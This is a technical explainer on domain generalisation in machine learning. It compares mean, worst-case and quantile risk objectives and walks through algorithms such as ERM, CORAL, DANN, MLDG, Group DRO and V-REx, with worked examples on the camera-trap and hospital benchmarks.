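# Worst-case, average-case and probabilistic objectives in domain generalisation, and why empirical risk minimisation is hard to beat

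## Domains, risks and three ways to define success

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on labelled data from several sources for use on sources that were not in the training data. A company may train a tumour detector on tissue slides from three hospitals and sell it to a fourth. An ecologist may train a species classifier on photographs from existing cameras in a forest and then use it on photographs from new cameras. Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Here they do not, so the classifier's accuracy on new photographs from the old cameras may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on photographs from the new cameras.

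Researchers have proposed dozens of specialised algorithms for this problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with the simplest method, which pools all the training data and minimises the average loss, and none beat it by a significant margin. The importance of that result depends partly on how success is defined. A predictor can have a low error on average over new sources, in the worst new source, or in most new sources, and the best predictor by one of these definitions may not be the best by another.

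### Domains, risk and the meta-distribution

A *domain* (many papers write "environment") is one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. One example is a camera trap, a fixed camera triggered by heat or motion that biologists use to monitor animal populations. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Cole and Gjoka, 2020) describes a contest in which the training and test photographs come from different cameras. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, adapts it into a benchmark of 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras. The input $x$ is a photograph, the label $y$ is one of 182 classes (one of them, "empty", covers about a third of the images), and the domain $e$ is the camera.

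Lighting, camera angle, vegetation, background and the animals that walk past differ between cameras. Suppose one training camera often photographs ocelots in front of the same fallen log. The log then predicts "ocelot" at that camera but not at others. It is a *spurious feature*, meaning one that predicts the label in the training domains through a relation that can change elsewhere.

The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

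$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^e}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

where $P^e$ is the domain's distribution and $\ell$ is a loss function. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the plain method mentioned above. With $n_e$ examples from training domain $e$ and $n$ examples altogether, it solves

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell(f(x_i^e),y_i^e)$$

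The formula does not use the domain an example came from, so domains with more examples get more weight. In iWildCam, the number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194, so under plain pooling the largest camera would count about 44 times as much as the median one.

Koh and colleagues randomly divided the cameras into 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. An ERM model had a macro F1 score of 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras but 31.0 on the test cameras. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and gives every species equal weight.

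To reason about cameras that nobody has installed yet, theorists usually assume that the training and test domains are both drawn from a *meta-distribution* $Q$, a probability distribution over domains. Examples are then drawn from each domain. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) credit this model to Baxter (1997, 2000). Their motivating example is flow cytometry, which measures individual cells in a blood sample. Each patient is a domain. A laboratory has records of past patients whose cells an expert has labelled, and the next patient is a new draw from $Q$.

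When the domain $e$ is drawn from a distribution $Q$, the risk $R^e(f)$ of a fixed predictor $f$ is a random variable. Its distribution is called the *risk distribution* of $f$. Two predictors can have the same mean risk but very differently shaped risk distributions.

### Domain generalisation and domain adaptation

In domain adaptation the learner has unlabelled data from the test domain during training. A new hospital might send a thousand slides without diagnoses, and the developer could adjust the detector to that hospital's staining before deployment. In domain generalisation the developer has no data from the new hospital. Most earlier work on transfer assumed access to data from the test domain, as Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf pointed out in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013).

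*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places two families of methods between the two problems. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using unlabelled test samples. Marginal transfer learning gives the predictor a second input, the distribution of unlabelled inputs in the current domain, so it computes $f(P_X,x)$ instead of $f(x)$. Blanchard and colleagues use marginal transfer learning, so one of the founding formulations of domain generalisation gives the predictor more information than most later work does. From here on, a predictor receives only $x$ unless stated otherwise.

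### Mean, maximum and quantile

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out three objectives side by side. The *average-case objective* minimises the mean risk over domains:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,[R^e(f)]$$

The *worst-case objective* minimises the largest risk over a stated set of domains $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(f)$$

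The *probabilistic objective* minimises the risk level that a stated fraction $\alpha$ of domains stays at or below:

$$\min_f \; q_\alpha(f), \qquad q_\alpha(f)=\min\{t : \Pr_{e\sim Q}(R^e(f)\le t)\ge\alpha\}$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the *quantile level*. At $\alpha=0.5$ the objective is the median risk across domains, which coincides with the average-case objective if every predictor's median risk equals its mean risk. At $\alpha=1$ it becomes the worst-case objective, except that it excludes domains with probability zero under $Q$, which a maximum over $\mathcal{E}$ would include. Eastwood and colleagues also propose an algorithm that minimises an estimate of $q_\alpha$ computed from the training domains.

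A small invented case shows how far the objectives can part. Let there be ten domains, all equally likely, and three predictors with these percentage errors:

| Predictor | Errors on the ten domains | Mean | Maximum | 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 39 | **10** | 39 | 9 |
| B | 18 on all ten | 18 | **18** | 18 |
| C | 8 on nine, 30 on one | 10.2 | 30 | **8** |

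A's errors add up to 100 and C's to 102, so their means are 10 and 10.2. The 0.9-quantile is the smallest error level that at least nine of the ten domains do not exceed, which is 9 for A, 18 for B and 8 for C. Each predictor is best under exactly one of the three objectives.

Whether B is a sensible choice depends on which errors matter most to its user. B's error is at least twice A's on nine of the ten domains, but on the tenth it is 18 and A's is 39. B is therefore a poor choice for an ecologist counting turkeys, but an excellent one for a hospital that happens to be the tenth domain. A's mean error is only 0.2 points lower than C's, so a small change in one domain can reverse their ranking. If A's error on the tenth domain had been 42, C would have had the lower mean.

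The quantile level matters as much as the choice to use a quantile. For any $\alpha$ up to 0.6, A has the lowest quantile. Between 0.6 and 0.8, A and C tie at 8, and from there up to 0.9, C has the lowest. With ten domains, any $\alpha$ above 0.9 requires covering all ten, so the quantile becomes the maximum and B has the lowest.

The 0.9-quantile also takes no account of how bad C's last domain is. Raise that error from 30 to 90 and the quantile stays at 8, although the maximum triples and the mean climbs to 16.2. A user who adopts the probabilistic objective accepts this: one domain in ten may fail, by any amount. (Statistical software often interpolates between neighbouring values, and would then typically report 12 for A and 10.2 for C. The order is the same, but the tail leaks into the figure, so anyone who reports a quantile over few domains should state the convention.)

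### Why every objective needs an assumption

Training data alone cannot guarantee a low value of any of the three. Suppose a task has two labels. In one possible world, all unseen hospitals label slides as the training hospitals do. In another, the unseen hospitals have the same slides with the labels swapped. The training data are identical in both worlds, so a learning algorithm produces the same predictor. Its errors at the unseen hospitals in the two worlds add up to 100%, so if the error is 5% in the first, it is 95% in the second. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an error below 50%. This holds for the maximum, the mean and any quantile, because within each world every unseen hospital has the same error.

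Swapped labels are unrealistic, but ruling them out already requires an assumption about how the domains are related. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) states more generally that no predictor can have a guarantee if training and test domains may differ arbitrarily.

A shared meta-distribution is one such assumption, and it suits the mean and the quantile best because the training domains are then a sample from the population that the objective describes. *Rural Readiness* (2026) rests on the same intuition that if even the worst predictor in a class does well on most of the randomly drawn domains, it should also do well on the next draw. The assumption helps less with the maximum, because a sample can miss rare domains. If a difficult kind of camera makes up 1% of $Q$, a random draw of 243 training cameras misses it about 9% of the time, and a draw of three training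 hospitals would miss an equally rare kind of hospital 97% of the time. Eastwood and colleagues therefore call the worst-case problem impossible to solve without restrictions on how the domains may differ.

Such restrictions take several forms. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. In the camera traps, both can change. Other theoretical work, reviewed in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), assumes that the test domains are mixtures of the training domains, or that all domains become similar after some learned transformation. Causal approaches assume that some features determine the label in the same way everywhere. That assumption is not enough by itself, and *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) also requires the training domains together to cover every value those causal features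 can take. It cites a proof that, in a simple linear setting, generalisation is impossible without such overlap.

Even when domains are sampled at random, *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) reports negative results on learning if the set of possible domains is unrestricted. Its positive result, for linear predictors, holds when the domains are conditionally Gaussian (roughly, the inputs with a given label follow a bell-shaped distribution in each domain) and there are enough training domains.

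Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe all such assumptions, including ERM's, as untestable. They are right about domains for which nobody has data. But a benchmark designer can make one of these assumptions true by construction, and splitting the iWildCam cameras at random does this. In Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, Koh and colleagues chose the hospital with the most distinctive-looking images as the test hospital, so we can infer little from a score there about performance at a hospital picked at random.

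### The benchmarks

Two families of datasets supply most of the evidence. DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for their comparison, holds seven image-classification datasets with few domains each:

- PACS has seven classes of image in four styles: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches.
- VLCS combines four collections of photographs that share five classes.
- Office-Home has 65 classes in art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs.
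- Terra Incognita shows wild animals at four camera-trap locations.
- DomainNet, much the largest with 586,575 images, has 345 classes in six styles.
- Rotated MNIST turns handwritten digits by six different angles, from 0 to 75 degrees.
- Colored MNIST has three domains and a planted spurious feature: in its usual form a red digit has an 80% or 90% chance of belonging to the first of two classes in the training domains and a 10% chance in the test domain, while the digit's shape indicates the right class 75% of the time everywhere.

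DomainBed holds out one domain, trains on the rest, and repeats this for each domain in turn. With only one test domain, the mean, the maximum and every quantile of test risk are equal, so a single run cannot distinguish the objectives.

Most of the WILDS datasets have many more domains, though Camelyon17, where the task is to predict whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, has only five, each a hospital. OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset on the biochemical properties of molecules, has 120,084. Each of its domains is a group of molecules with a similar structure, and the groups average fewer than four molecules. In both datasets, as in iWildCam, the test domains are absent from training, and Koh and colleagues use the term *domain generalisation* only for this case. They call it *subpopulation shift* when every test domain also occurs in training but in a different proportion. An example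 is CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, whose domains are the demographic groups that a comment mentions.

The official scores in WILDS reflect different objectives. Camelyon17 uses average accuracy, while CivilComments uses the lowest accuracy across demographic groups. In FMoW, the task is to classify land use in satellite images from later years than the training images, and the score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions. In the Amazon dataset, the task is to predict star ratings, and each reviewer is a domain. Its score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which is equivalent to using the 0.9-quantile of their error rates.

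## The average-case objective and the algorithms that pursue it

### Origins

The first formal treatment of domain generalisation used a mean. Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), worked on the flow cytometry problem, in which each patient is a domain. They assumed independent draws throughout, of patients from the meta-distribution $Q$ and of cells from each patient's distribution. The quantity to minimise was the expected loss on a random cell from a random patient:

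$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^e}\,[\ell(f(P_X^e,x),y)]$$

where $P_X^e$ is the distribution of the patient's unlabelled cells.

The mean is mathematically more convenient than the maximum or the quantile because drawing a patient and then a cell from that patient is equivalent to drawing a cell from a mixture of all patients. The objective is therefore an ordinary risk, the expected loss under that mixture, and much of the theory of supervised learning still applies. The training examples are not independent, however, because cells from the same patient share that patient's peculiarities. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, call expected risk over domains the conceptually simplest goal and say that authors often assume it without stating it.

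*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013), which gave the problem its name, kept the meta-distribution and the expected error but added the assumption that the probability of a label given the input, $P(y\mid x)$, is the same in every domain or changes smoothly with the distribution of inputs. Even when $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in every domain, a change in the inputs can make predictions worse if the model is too simple. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve is accurate only near the training inputs, so it gives worse predictions for a patient whose cells lie far from them.

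Their remedy, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis, transforms the inputs before any classifier sees them. It looks for a transformation that keeps the information about the label and makes the domains look alike. They measure how unlike the domains are by the *distributional variance*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\lVert\mu_e-\bar\mu\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of training domains, $\mu_e$ is the average over inputs in domain $e$ of a long (possibly infinite) list of features, and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of these averages. With a suitable list of features, the variance is zero only if all the domains have the same distribution of inputs.

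They tested the method on blood samples from 30 transplant patients, leaving out one patient at a time. It raised the mean accuracy of a classifier trained on pooled data from 92.0% to 92.7%, and that of a classifier that also used each patient's unlabelled cells from 93.2% to 94.8%. These gains are small, but the reported deviation around the second mean fell more, from 7.2 points to 3.8. On a second task, predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, the improvement was consistent but not statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledged that their assumption fails in many applications, and that they did not know how to generalise in those.

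### Pooled and domain-balanced averages

Nobody can compute the mean risk directly, because $Q$ is unknown. Estimating it takes two substitutions. The mean over all domains becomes a mean over the $N$ training domains, and the risk in each training domain becomes the average loss on its $n_e$ examples. The result is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell(f(x_i^e),y_i^e)$$

This is *domain-balanced* ERM. Blanchard, Lee and Scott minimised a version of it with a penalty on complicated predictors. Plain ERM pools the examples, which gives domain $e$ the weight $n_e/n$ rather than $1/N$. The two objectives are equal when all domains have the same number of examples.

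Suppose a developer has 7,000 slides from one large hospital and 1,000 from each of three small ones. Pooling gives the large hospital a weight of 0.7 and each small one 0.1. Balancing gives each hospital 0.25. Take two predictors with these percentage errors:

| Predictor | Large hospital | Each small hospital | Pooled average | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 20 | **8.8** | 16 |
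| V | 13 | 9 | 11.8 | **10** |

Pooled ERM chooses U and balanced ERM chooses V. If the next customer is a hospital drawn at random from the same population, the balanced average is the natural estimate of the predictor's error there. The pooled average estimates how often the predictor is wrong on a random slide, so a developer who cares about the total number of misread slides may prefer it.

Whether the two averages differ in the long run depends on how domain size and risk are related. In the journal version of their work, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish a model in which the number of examples is independent of the domain's distribution from a more general one in which the two may be linked. Under independence, the pooled average of a fixed predictor's losses is still correct on average, but it varies more with the draw of hospitals than the equal average does. With weights of 0.7,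 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it varies about as much as an equal average over 1.9 hospitals. If large hospitals have better scanners, pooling will understate the error at a typical hospital, however many hospitals contribute data.

Balancing has a drawback too, because it can increase sampling noise. If individual losses vary equally in every hospital, the balanced average of these 10,000 slides has as much within-hospital sampling noise as a pooled average of about 5,100. The problem is much worse in iWildCam, where full balancing would give the only photograph from one camera as much weight as all 8,494 from another.

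Papers do not always make clear which average their method minimises. A training loop that draws equally many examples from each domain at every step minimises the balanced average, even if the paper calls it ERM.

### Feature alignment: CORAL, MMD and DANN

Most of the specialised algorithms that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared with ERM keep the average loss and add something to it. The comparison scores all of them on mean accuracy over held-out domains. We can split the predictor into a *featuriser* $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of $d$ numbers, and a classifier, which predicts the label from those numbers.

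Feature alignment adds a penalty when the features have different distributions in different training domains. It is the neural-network descendant of the 2013 method. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. *Deep CORAL* (2016) introduced the neural-network version for domain adaptation, where it aligned training data with test data. In domain generalisation the penalty applies to pairs of training domains instead:

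$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\sum_{e<e'}\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_e-C_{e'}\rVert_F^2$$

Here $C_e$ is the covariance matrix of the features in domain $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose two features each have variance 1 in both of two domains, and their covariance is 0.8 in one domain and 0 in the other. The matrices differ by 0.8 in their two off-diagonal entries, so the penalty is $(0.64+0.64)/16=0.08$ before multiplying by $\lambda$. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use a version that also matches the feature means.

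Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes, such as one cluster instead of two. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), a chapter by CORAL's inventors, names this as a limitation of CORAL. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect such differences. It is the distance between the averages $\mu_e$ and $\mu_{e'}$ defined above, but computed on the learned features, so for two domains its square is proportional to the distributional variance.

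Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) replace the fixed measure of distance with a second network, which learns to predict an example's domain from its features. Training adjusts the featuriser to make that prediction harder. If even a good second network does no better than chance, the features carry little information about the domain.

All three penalties rest on the assumption that features with the same distribution in every training domain will probably have it in a new domain too, and that the relation between those features and the label will also hold there. The penalties do not use the labels, so they cannot measure whether that relation holds. A featuriser that outputs the same numbers for every image has a penalty of zero but is useless, so the average loss has to stay in the objective.

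Alignment can also do harm when class frequencies differ between domains. Suppose ocelots appear in 10% of the photographs from one camera and 60% of those from another. If the features have identical distributions at both cameras, any classifier that uses only those features must predict "ocelot" equally often at both. Its error rates at the two cameras then add up to at least 50%, so their mean is at least 25%. The class-conditional variant of DANN avoids this problem by matching features across cameras separately for ocelots and for empty frames.

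Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) use information theory to reach a similarly qualified conclusion in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*. In their analysis, matching features across training domains helps in new domains if some classifier could predict the labels from those features almost without error. They also argue that matching features is not enough on its own, and that the gradients of the loss (the directions in which each domain's data would move the model's parameters) need to match across training domains too.

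### Mixup and meta-learning

Inter-domain Mixup leaves the loss function alone and changes the training examples. It takes an example $(x,y)$ from one domain and $(x',y')$ from another, draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains on the blend:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x',\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)y'$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, an ocelot at one camera and an empty frame at another become a double exposure labelled "70% ocelot, 30% empty". The method makes sense if new domains lie between the old ones and the right label changes roughly in proportion to the blend. This is plausible when domains differ in brightness or colour, but much less so for Rotated MNIST, where blending a digit rotated by 15 degrees with one rotated by 45 gives two overlapping digits rather than one rotated by 30.

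Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), introduced in *Learning to Generalize* (2017), simulates the arrival of a new domain during training. At each iteration, as *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes it, the algorithm picks one training domain at random and sets it aside. It computes the gradient of the loss $F$ on the remaining domains and takes a trial step of size $\alpha$. Then it measures the loss $G$ on the domain it set aside, using the parameters after the trial step. The real update starts from the original parameters $\theta$ and reduces both losses together:

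$$\min_\theta\;F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

If $\alpha$ were zero, this would be ERM with a different weight on the domain set aside. For a small positive $\alpha$, a first-order Taylor expansion, which *Domain Generalization with Pseudo-Domain Label for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) also uses to interpret the method, shows what is new:

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

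The last term is a dot product of gradients. It lowers the objective when a step that helps the remaining domains also helps the one set aside. At the camera in front of the fallen log, relying more on the log reduces the loss, but it may increase the loss at other cameras. The gradients then conflict, and the term raises the objective. Relying more on the ocelot's coat reduces the loss at all the cameras, so the gradients align.

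MLDG therefore relies on the shift to a new domain resembling the shifts among the training domains. This may be reasonable when the training data come from many cameras. But PACS has only three training domains once one is held out for testing, so MLDG can simulate only three shifts, and learning to generalise from photographs and cartoons to art may not help much with sketches.

### Adaptation from unlabelled test inputs

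Unlike the methods so far, marginal transfer learning, the method of the 2011 paper, also uses the new domain's unlabelled inputs. An expert labelling blood cells works in much the same way. She looks at a plot of the patient's whole sample and draws a boundary around the right cluster, wherever it lies for that patient.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott implemented this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two objects are. Theirs is a product:

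$$k\big((P_1,x_1),(P_2,x_2)\big)=k_P(P_1,P_2)\,k_X(x_1,x_2)$$

A training cell influences a prediction most when it resembles the new cell and comes from a patient whose overall sample resembles the new patient's. Setting $k_P$ to 1 for every pair of patients removes the second condition and, with equal sample sizes, gives pooled ERM. The 2011 experiment trained marginal transfer and pooled ERM on 1,000 cells from each of 10 patients and tested them on 25 other patients. Their mean errors were 2.29% and 2.32%, respectively. A difference of three cells in 10,000, from one division of the patients, is weak evidence of any advantage for marginal transfer.

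In theory, a larger gain is possible when a domain's inputs carry information about its labelling rule. If the inputs completely determine the rule, the best marginal-transfer predictor does as well in each new domain as the best predictor made for that domain alone. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the method can do no better than pooling if the inputs carry no information about the rule. Most real problems presumably fall between these extremes.

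Later versions use neural networks. According to *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, many of them summarise the domain by an average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sigma(x_i)$, where a network or a kernel computes $\sigma$ for each unlabelled input. Adaptive risk minimisation combines this idea with meta-learning. During training, it takes a batch from a single domain, adapts the predictor using only the inputs, and then minimises the adapted predictor's loss on the labels. One version adapts the predictor by giving it the average as an extra input. Others change the network's normalisation statistics or its parameters.

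These methods need a batch of inputs known to come from one domain. A hospital can supply one if it has a thousand stored slides, but not if it is sending its first slide. When such a method beats ERM on average, some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from better learning from the training domains.

### What the mean hides

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a small example of the drawback of minimising mean error. One predictor has an error of 0.3 in every domain. Another has an error of 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM chooses the second because its mean error is lower, at 0.25. With two equally common labels, an error of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, so if the domains are hospitals, the second predictor is useless to half of them.

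Collecting more data does not stop ERM from choosing the uneven predictor, which fails in half of all domains. Suppose every domain supplies enough examples to measure its risk exactly. With four training domains drawn at random, the uneven predictor fails in three or four of them about 31% of the time. Its average error is then higher than the steady predictor's, so ERM chooses the steady one. With 100 training domains, ERM chooses the steady predictor less than 2% of the time, because the average over more domains is a better estimate of the mean risk.

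Dwork and her colleagues count this as a failure of standard ERM, since they want an acceptable error in almost every domain. They are right for a user who cannot tell in advance which half a new hospital belongs to and cannot accept an even chance of a high error. But a hospital that can label a hundred of its own slides would soon find out which half it is in, and could use the uneven predictor if it works there and the steady one if it does not. Over all hospitals, the mean error would then be about 0.15, lower than with either predictor alone, and the maximum would be about 0.3, no higher than with the steady one. Marginal transfer could achieve the same without labels from the new hospital, if the inputs differ visibly between the two halves.

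## Worst-case objectives: Group DRO, risk extrapolation and invariance

By the worst-case objective, Dwork and colleagues' steady predictor beats the uneven one, because its largest error is 0.3 and the other's is 0.5. That example fixes the possible domains in advance, but a developer who sells a tumour detector has no such list and must choose the set $\mathcal{E}$ of domains over which to take the maximum. If $\mathcal{E}$ contains only the training hospitals, a predictor can rely on anything that works at all of them. If it contains every conceivable distribution, including those with swapped labels, no predictor has a better worst case than a coin toss. Most of the algorithms below use one of three smaller sets: mixtures of the training domains, mixtures in which some weights are negative, and all the domains that could result from tampering with the inputs.

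### Mixtures of the training domains

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the test data are a mixture of known groups in unknown proportions. Their method is *Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. If the groups are the $N$ training domains, the allowed set is

$$\Big\{\sum_{e=1}^{N} q_e P^e \;:\; q_e\ge 0,\ \sum_e q_e=1\Big\}$$

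This set is infinite, but its worst member is always a single training domain. Risk is an average over examples, so the risk in a mixture is the weighted average of the risks in its parts:

$$\sum_e q_e R^e(f)\;\le\;\sum_e q_e \max_{e'}R^{e'}(f)\;=\;\max_{e'}R^{e'}(f)$$

The inequality becomes an equality when all the weight is on the worst domain, so the largest error over all mixtures is the error on that domain. In the ten-domain example, predictors A, B and C therefore still have maximum errors of 39, 18 and 30 when the test data can be any mixture of the ten domains.

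The weights are still useful in training. Group DRO keeps a current weight for each domain and alternates between two steps. One step multiplies each weight by an exponential of that domain's loss and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$q_e\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_e\,\exp(\eta R^e)}{\sum_{e'}q_{e'}\exp(\eta R^{e'})}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The other step adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Here are two rounds with three hospitals, invented losses and $\eta=1$:

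| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loss in round 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Weight after round 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Loss in round 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

In round 1 the three multipliers are $e^{0.2}=1.22$, $e^{0.3}=1.35$ and $e^{0.9}=2.46$, which add up to 5.03, so hospital 3 gets a weight of 2.46/5.03, or 0.49. Training with the new weights lowers hospital 3's loss to 0.6 but raises hospital 1's somewhat. Hospital 3's weight rises again in round 2 because its loss is still the highest. It will fall once hospital 3 has a lower loss than the other two.

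The published algorithm draws one example (in practice a small batch) at a time and updates the weight of the group it came from. An earlier version, by Oren and three of the same researchers, switched to whichever group had the worst average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between their algorithm's worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the number of steps $T$, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

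Their best-known test is Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The four combinations of bird and background are the groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. ERM averaged 97.0% accuracy but reached only 63.7% in its worst group. Group DRO averaged 93.5% and reached 91.4% in its worst group, provided that the researchers regularised the network or stopped training early enough to keep it from fitting every training example.

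Training on equally many images from each group is simpler and achieves much of that gain, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%. But equal sampling did not help on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Worst-group accuracy there was 66.4% for ERM, 64.8% for equal sampling and 77.7% for Group DRO. Equal weights are right only if all groups are about equally hard to learn, whereas Group DRO shifts weight to the harder groups during training.

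Some other fixed set of weights might have done as well. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, the Group DRO solution also minimises a weighted average of the group losses, but finding the right weights requires solving the Group DRO problem first. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result and draws a pessimistic conclusion from it. If the fallen log predicts ocelots at every training camera, it will normally predict them in a weighted average of those cameras too, so the Group DRO objective does not discourage a model from using it. Waterbirds does not expose this weakness, because its training data include some waterbirds on land. In Koh and colleagues' terms, it tests subpopulation shift, not domain generalisation.

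### Mixtures with negative weights

Suppose a background feature agrees with the label in 90% of the photographs from one camera and 80% of those from another, and the cameras are otherwise alike. In any mixture of the two, the feature agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, go beyond this range by allowing negative weights, with the weights still summing to 1. A weight of 1.5 on the second camera and −0.5 on the first gives an agreement of 75%. Weights of 8 and −7 give 10%, as for a camera where the feature nearly always misleads. The method assumes that new domains differ from the training domains in the same ways that those differ from one another, but perhaps by much more.

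A predictor that uses only this feature has errors of 10% and 20% at the two cameras, while one that ignores it has an error of 25% at both. Group DRO therefore chooses the predictor that uses the feature. If the first camera instead has a weight of $-a$ and the second $1+a$, that predictor's risk becomes $20+10a$, while the other's stays at 25. Once $a$ exceeds 0.5, the predictor that ignores the feature has the lower maximum risk. Extrapolation can therefore discourage the use of a spurious feature even when the feature reduces error in every training domain, as long as it does so by different amounts.

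With $N$ domains and a minimum weight of $-a$, the objective has a simple closed form, which Krueger and colleagues give and which Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, use to show that the worst case is again one of $N$ possibilities:

$$\max_{\sum_e q_e=1,\ q_e\ge -a}\ \sum_e q_e R^e(f)\;=\;(1+Na)\,\max_e R^e(f)\;-\;a\sum_e R^e(f)$$

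The formula follows from first giving every domain its minimum weight. These weights sum to $-Na$, so a weight of $1+Na$ remains, and the weighted risk is greatest when all of it goes to the domain with the largest risk. At $a=0$ the formula reduces to Group DRO.

In the ten-domain example with $a=0.1$, the worst domain gets a weight of 1.9 and each of the others −0.1, and the objective is twice the maximum minus the mean:

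| Predictor | Maximum | Mean | Extrapolated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 10 | 68 |
| B | 18 | 18 | **18** |
| C | 30 | 10.2 | 49.8 |

B already had the lowest maximum risk, and extrapolation widens its lead over A from 21 points to 50. B's figure does not change because its ten risks are equal, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same result.

A's figure of 68% may not be its error in any possible domain. With $a=0.3$ the figure would be 126%, which is impossible for an error rate. Negative weights can imply negative probabilities for some examples, so Krueger and colleagues use the term "quasiprobability distributions". The two-camera example avoids this problem because the cameras differ in only one respect and the agreement stays between 0 and 100%.

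Negative weights also penalise some improvements. If A's error in one of its best domains fell from 5 to 0 and nothing else changed, its extrapolated worst case would rise from 68 to 68.5. Krueger and colleagues defend this property by arguing that an unusually low risk in one domain may come from a feature that will fail elsewhere. That suspicion is reasonable when the domains are equally difficult, but some cameras have lower error because they have a better view.

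In practice they recommend a different formula, *V-REx*, which penalises the variance of the training risks:

$$\min_f\;\sum_{e}R^e(f)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^N(f)\big)$$

They found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than the minimax version. At $\beta=0$ it is domain-balanced ERM, and as $\beta$ grows it forces the risks to be equal. With errors written as fractions, the variances in the ten-domain example are 0.0095 for A, 0 for B and 0.0044 for C. V-REx therefore selects A for $\beta$ below about 4, C from there to about 179, and B above that, while the minimax version selects B for every $a$ from zero upwards. V-REx balances low mean risk against equal risks across domains, and is a worst-case method only for large $\beta$.

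Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification, and propose a slightly different variance penalty with a rule for setting its strength. Any method that equalises risks still has a more basic problem. If one hospital has blurry slides, every predictor will have high error there, and the method can equalise the risks only by doing worse at the other hospitals. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this, and V-REx performed poorly in their simulations when the noise differed between domains.

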